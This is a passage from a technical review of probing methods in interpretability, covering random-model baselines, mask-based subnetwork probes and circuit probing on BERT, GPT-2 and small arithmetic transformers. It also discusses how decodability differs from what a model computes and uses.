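The paper applied its test to three sets of linear probes, using 100 random models for each set. The sentiment probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the average vector at each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random models. The advantage over random models grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have detected a difference.

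On part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers passed. The third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. Here the random versions kept the trained embeddings, as Cao and colleagues' reset encoder does. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after all the random layers, which shows that random layers can make information harder for a linear probe to extract. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random average. With 100 draws, the p-value can't fall below 0.0099 however large the difference, so it helps to report the effect size as well.

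### Choosing what to randomize

A full reset is only one option, and the same paper recommends that researchers report which one they chose.

Resetting one block tests whether a property depends on that block. The other layers keep their trained weights, so a mask can still select from them.

Rotating the vectors at one layer multiplies them by a random orthogonal matrix R, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. A linear probe on those vectors can undo this completely, since Ah = (ARᵀ)(Rh), and so can MLP-1, which starts by multiplying its input by a matrix. If the rotation happens halfway through BERT, however, a mask has to work with later layers whose weights no longer fit the vectors, even though the vectors still contain all their information. A drop in the mask's score would suggest that it relied on how the trained layers work together. This would help separate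 the effect of losing information from the effect of layers no longer working together, since a full reset causes both at once.

A probe can be tested on **an early checkpoint**, which has had some training, instead of a random model. Lepori and colleagues probed checkpoints of their a² + b model during training. The mask's accuracy on a² rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, when the model's accuracy on new examples began to climb rapidly. The linear and nonlinear probes decoded a² almost perfectly from nearly the start, so their scores were of little use for finding when the model learned to compute it.

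Shuffling the labels keeps the trained model but breaks the link between inputs and answers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with ten permutations across three model seeds, swapping whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a parity task, the average control accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% baseline, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This is good evidence that the real labels mattered, but not that the probes have low capacity, because labels shuffled this way have no pattern that carries over to new inputs. Even a probe that memorized every training label would score near the baseline on held-out data. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, a word keeps its random tag in new sentences, so memorizing the tags improves accuracy on held-out data.

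Different ways of changing the labels can also measure different things about the same probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a reasoning chain would lead to a correct answer. Patching works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how easily the probe can memorize positions. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe can then learn only each position's success rate, so any higher score on the real labels must come from telling apart states at the same position.

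### What a small p-value leaves open

A significant result doesn't necessarily mean that a model learned the tags a probe predicts. Li and colleagues' prefix got 74.48% of the random tags right on trained GPT-2 and 7.66% on randomly initialized GPT-2. If 20 randomly initialized copies all scored near 7.66%, the p-value would be 0.048, and the test would count the result as significant, even though GPT-2 encodes nothing about those tags. The test would correctly detect that training made GPT-2 easier for the prefix to use, but a researcher who didn't know the tags were random might conclude that GPT-2 had learned them.

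A probe that fails on random weights scores low on every random model, so almost any success on the trained model will beat those scores. If masks fail in the same way, they will pass this test easily whether or not they learn much of the task themselves. Running the test on the control task as well would expose the problem.

A significant score also doesn't show that the model uses the property, or that it computes the property in the layer under study. If the random baseline resets all the model's weights, including the embeddings, the trained model may score higher only because its embeddings are better.

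The test also doesn't single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A mask that keeps only A reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does a mask that keeps only B. Testing more random networks wouldn't help to choose between these masks, but setting the units directly would. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the mask that keeps only B can't reproduce. Setting B to 1 rules out the mask that keeps only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units.

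## Can a mask teach a trained model something it did not already compute?

A random network has no learned features, so a mask that succeeds there has built its answer from random weights. A trained network has many useful features, and a mask might combine them to compute something the network itself never did. Such a mask would score high on the trained model and low on the random one. Cao and colleagues expect the same pattern from an ideal probe, so the random baseline can't detect this kind of learning.

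Several groups have used masks to try to teach trained networks new tasks without changing any weights, because they wanted an efficient replacement for fine-tuning.

### New tasks from frozen weights

In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) started with networks trained on ImageNet. For each new task, they froze the network, trained a new output layer and learned a mask over the individual weights in the other layers. Each mask initially kept every weight. Even a filter with four weights has 16 masked versions, so a mask can give a frozen network many new filters.

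The table gives the percentage of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. In the last column, the mask covers a network with random weights.

| New task | Output layer only | Mask | Fine-tuning | Mask on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 29.97 | 18.41 | 17.17 | 66.24 |
| Car models | 47.20 | 10.38 | 8.17 | 77.79 |
| Flower species | 14.01 | 5.23 | 3.44 | 71.17 |
| Painters | 44.40 | 28.67 | 24.40 | 64.74 |
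| Sketched objects | 49.14 | 20.09 | 19.22 | 43.75 |

The masks achieved between 79% and 97% of the improvement that fine-tuning made over training the output layer alone. On car models, masking the trained network gave an accuracy 67 points higher than masking the randomly initialized one. Interpreted as a probing result, this gap would suggest that the ImageNet network already distinguished 196 models of car, although an output layer trained on its features got only 53% right. That interpretation is even harder to accept for paintings, because the masked network identified the right painter out of 195 71% of the time, and ImageNet training does little to encourage a network to distinguish painters.

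The masks removed 4.5% of the weights for flowers and 30.5% for paintings. Mallya and colleagues interpret this share as how much the network needed to change. That differs from treating a mask as a way to uncover what was already there. On sketches, a mask over random weights made fewer errors than a new output layer on the trained features.

*Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* applied the idea to eleven language tasks, including two of the three that Cao and colleagues used. It masked ten of BERT's twelve layers. Its output layer had random weights and a mask of its own, so the finished classifier contained no newly trained real-valued weights. These are average development scores over four runs:

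| Task on BERT | Fine-tuning | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Named entities | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Judging grammatical acceptability | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation | 80.9 | 80.3 |

Masks did less well on RoBERTa for the task with the least training data, where they scored 69.2 against 78.2 for fine-tuning.

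The paper also plotted BERT's sentence vectors for the film reviews in two dimensions. Positive and negative reviews overlapped before masking and formed nearly separate groups afterward, much as they did after fine-tuning. A two-dimensional plot can hide a distinction that exists in the full 768 dimensions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that linear probes detect sentiment in BERT well above chance. So BERT probably had some of this information already, but the mask reorganized it considerably. Masks trained from different random starting points also differed but performed about equally well. This counts against the idea that a mask uncovers the one subnetwork BERT uses for a task, though BERT might contain several.

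#### Deleting one weight in a hundred

Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, found that a mask can teach BERT a task by removing a small fraction of its weights. For recognizing paraphrases, setting 1.3% of the weights to zero gave an F1 of 91.3, compared with 90.7 for fine-tuning. For a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, setting 12.9% to zero gave 81.5% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for fine-tuning.

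These masks change the model more than the percentages suggest. On the paraphrase task, the deleted weights had an average size of 0.038, while the same number of BERT's smallest weights would have averaged 0.0003. Specifying which 1.3% of the 84.9 million weights in BERT's layer matrices to delete also takes about 8.5 million bits, or roughly 2,400 bits for each of the 3,500 training pairs, whose labels are one bit each.

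Radiya-Dixit and Wang then shuffled BERT's weights and trained a mask on them. The masked model's F1 on paraphrases was 81.2, no better than answering "paraphrase" every time. Training only the output layer on the intact BERT gave the same F1, because that classifier always answered "paraphrase".

Their conclusion that good masks exist only for pretrained weights is too strong. The score for masks on pretrained weights also fell to 82.0 when the learning rate was ten times lower, so a failure of training could explain the low score on shuffled weights. The output layer's score is also doubtful. At the learning rate they give for ordinary weights, 345 training steps can move each weight by only about 0.007, so the layer may have barely learned.

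Still, taken at face value, the scores of 91.3 and 81.2 look like ideal probing results. But the random baseline is equally consistent with BERT already recognizing paraphrases and with the mask teaching it to do so, using features that shuffling destroys.

#### Larger models

Masks have since worked on much newer models. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) used them to adapt language models to questions about images. In a model with 500 million parameters, a binary mask that removed 0.05% of the eligible weights raised accuracy on one benchmark from 5.7% to 59.1%, compared with 57.8% for full fine-tuning. The starting score was so low that part of the gain probably came from learning the expected form of an answer. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes masks as an extra step for models that have already been fine-tuned.

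Zhang and colleagues describe their method as selecting existing connections without adding knowledge. A binary mask does leave every surviving weight unchanged, but labeled examples determine which connections survive, and that choice can carry a great deal of information about the task. Zhang and colleagues also prove that masks have no more capacity than fine-tuning when both can move the weights equally far. Fine-tuning can learn almost anything, so this limit is too loose to reassure anyone using a mask as a probe.

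### What would stop a subnetwork probe from doing the same?

Cao and colleagues cite all three earlier masking papers but say their aim is different, since they use pruning to reveal what a model already captures rather than to learn new tasks. But this aim doesn't constrain gradient descent, so something in the method has to favor existing computations over new ones.

The training loss is equally low whether the mask found a tagger already in the model or built one, because it rewards correct labels, as the loss in *Piggyback* does. The trained head doesn't help distinguish these cases either, since it gives the probe another place to store what it learns.

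Cao and colleagues' penalty looks more promising, but it applies to the weights a mask keeps, while a mask learns by deleting weights. Every deletion that teaches BERT something new therefore lowers both the penalty and the task loss. To favor what BERT already computes, the penalty would have to increase with each deletion, so that the probe departed from the original network only when the task required it. A strong penalty on kept weights does leave the mask fewer to work with, but at its higher settings it also made the probe miss names that BERT encodes.

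Masking whole neurons restricts the probe, because such a mask has far fewer settings than the weight-level masks that matched fine-tuning. On named entities in trained BERT, the subnetwork probe scored 5.7 points below fine-tuning, whereas the weight-level masks in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* came within 0.1 points on the same corpus. The coarse gates and the penalty together evidently limited the probe. It might have lost some ability to learn, some ability to find what BERT encodes, or both.

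A more direct test would be to train a mask to make a trained model output something it has no reason to compute. This can be done with small models trained on arithmetic.

### Circuit probing

The best evidence that a mask can fail to teach a model a variable it did not already compute comes from circuit probing, which Lepori and colleagues used on their arithmetic models. It looks for a variable in one block of a transformer (the attention or feed-forward part of a single layer). The method is based on the idea that if a block computes a variable, part of that block should add similar updates to the model's vectors for inputs that share the variable's value.

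The neuron-level mask covers only the chosen block, and continuous sparsification trains it. Its objective involves no predicted labels. For each input i in a batch, it measures how much of the total similarity falls on inputs with the same label:

shareᵢ = Σ(same label) exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ(all others) exp(sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the block's updates for inputs i and j, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a batch of four inputs, two with each label, each share is 1/3 if all the updates are equally similar and 0.79 if the two labels produce opposite updates. Training raises the average share and applies a small penalty to the columns the mask keeps.

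The method stores the masked block's update for one random training example of each value. It then gives a new input the label of the stored update most similar to the input's own update. This readout has no trained weights, so it can't itself learn a new grouping.

#### Squares modulo 113

One model learned to compute a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). It could have done this by squaring each input or by multiplying a + b by a − b. Another learned a² + b, which requires squaring a but not b. These are the accuracies for each model's attention block after training, in percent:

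| Model's task | Variable | Mask | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² − b² | a² | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| | −b² | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| | a + b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | a − b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a² + b | a² | Over 90 | 100 | 100 |
| | b² | 54.9 | 100 | 100 |

For the first model, all three methods indicate that the block squares its inputs. The masks for a + b and a − b removed every weight in the block, which makes sense when none of the weights help and keeping them is penalized.

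The methods give different results for b² in the second model, where the mask's chance accuracy is about 50%, and for when that model learned to compute a². The parametric probes succeeded on a² almost from the start of training, while the mask's accuracy rose gradually. The mask's accuracy still rose before the model's accuracy on new pairs of numbers, which became nearly perfect by epoch 17,500.

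A separate method supports the mask results. Lepori and colleagues searched for the part of the model's vector that carries a² and replaced it with the same part from another input, to see whether the answer changed to match. This worked better as training went on, but it never worked for b².

The linear and nonlinear probes sometimes give different results. On the model trained for two arithmetic tasks, the linear probe was as selective as the mask.

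### Was it the mask, the loss or the readout?

Circuit probing differs from a linear probe in what it trains (a mask), its training objective (clustering), and how it makes predictions (nearest neighbor). Any of these differences could explain why it didn't decode b².

The readout explains much of the 54.9% score. Because pairs of numbers such as 4 and 109 have the same square modulo 113, one stored example per square covers only 57 of the 113 possible numbers. If the masked block only passes on which number b was, the readout gets those 57 right, for an accuracy of 50.4%. Lepori and colleagues also explain that 50% means the block only identifies the number. A score of 54.9% therefore reflects substantial information about b. With a stored example for every number, the same block would probably have scored close to 100% on b² without squaring anything.

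The linear probe had that advantage. Its training set contained a third of all pairs, so each value of b appeared about 38 times with the correct square, and the probe was never tested on an unfamiliar value of b. A fairer comparison would train the linear probe on one number from each pair with the same square, such as 4 and 109, and test it on the other. If the model doesn't treat the two numbers alike, the probe should do badly too.

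The readout is only part of the explanation, because the mask was also trained with those labels. The clustering loss pushed it to produce similar updates for 4 and 109, and for every other such pair. A mask that did this would have scored near 100%. The block already contained weights that square a number, and a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the mask had useful parts to work with. This is evidence that a neuron-level mask can fail to build a new computation from trained parts.

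It is less clear how far the evidence extends. An attention block of that size has 512 output columns, so its mask has at most 512 bits. Specifying an arbitrary pairing of 112 numbers takes about 301 bits. The mask therefore had few bits to spare, and most of its settings were probably useless for this purpose. Cao and colleagues' neuron-level mask on BERT has 55,296 bits, about a hundred times as many, spread over twelve layers.

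#### Changing the mask alone

An appendix to the circuit probing paper helps show how much the mask itself matters by replacing it with a trained linear map while keeping the clustering loss and the nearest-neighbor readout. This contrastive linear probe did poorly overall. It still distinguished relevant from irrelevant variables in the a² − b² and two-task models, but not in the a² + b model.

| Method | What it trains | Objective | Readout | Result for b² |
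|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Linear layer | Predict the label | The trained layer | 100% |
| Contrastive linear probe | Linear map | Cluster by label | Nearest neighbor | Low |
| Circuit probing | Mask | Cluster by label | Nearest neighbor | 54.9% |
| Subnetwork probe | Mask and head | Predict the label | The trained head | Not tested |

Changing only the loss and the readout removed the linear probe's perfect score on b², so the mask wasn't needed to avoid that false positive. But the mask still detected a² under conditions where the linear map did not. Lepori and colleagues reasonably conclude that the new objective alone can't account for circuit probing's success. The ablation changes the loss and the readout together, however, so it can't separate their effects.

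The missing result in the last row matters most for Cao and colleagues' claim. A subnetwork probe with every gate open is a linear probe on the block's output. Lepori and colleagues found that linear probes gave nearly the same results whether they read a block's update or the full vector. A subnetwork probe could therefore decode b² perfectly if the mask left the block intact and the head memorized 113 squares. Circuit probing is good evidence that a mask without a trained head does not teach a model something it did not already compute, but it gives no reason to expect the same of the 2021 probe, which has a trained head.

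### Decodable, computed and used

The perfect scores on b² were correct. A variable is decodable from a vector if some function recovers it, so b² is decodable from any vector that identifies b. The a² + b model must keep track of b to answer correctly, which makes b² decodable too. Similarly, a² was decodable early in training, when the model passed on the value of a but had not yet learned to square it.

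Saying that the model computes b² is a stronger claim than saying that b² is decodable, because it means that some part of the model treats 4 and 109 alike. Doing so would work against the a² + b model's task, since the two numbers lead to different answers. A linear probe with a label for every number tests whether b² is decodable, while circuit probing comes closer to testing whether the block computes it. Their scores therefore disagree partly because the two methods test different things.

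Erasing information can obscure the same distinction, because a drop in accuracy alone is poor evidence of what a model or circuit was computing. When Lepori and colleagues removed everything a linear probe could use to decode b², the model's accuracy dropped, as if the model used b². They explain that erasing b² this way also erases b. Removing the mask's circuit for b² also severely damaged the model's performance, even though that circuit had failed to compute b².

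The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows all the variables it needs. In GPT-2 Small, linear probes could predict from an early layer onward whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The masks also did well on most attention blocks, so their accuracy didn't show where GPT-2 computes this. Removing the circuits did show it, because the largest loss of grammatical agreement came from the attention block in layer 6, while removing random sets of neurons of the same size had no such effect. A mask's score on a real language model may therefore be almost as permissive as a linear probe's.

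A model can also contain a variable without using it to choose its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. Let Z be 0 or 1, and let a model give its two possible answers the scores 0 and Z − 2. The model always chooses the first answer, but the second score determines Z exactly.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar split in models that close nested brackets. Probes could decode how many brackets were open, but on the harder versions of the task, erasing the directions that encode this number from the model's vectors did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection. They also found signs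 that the erased directions help determine where the model attends, so an intervention at one place can miss a use somewhere else.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer vectors, even though swapping those vectors changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from vectors that no longer affected the answer.
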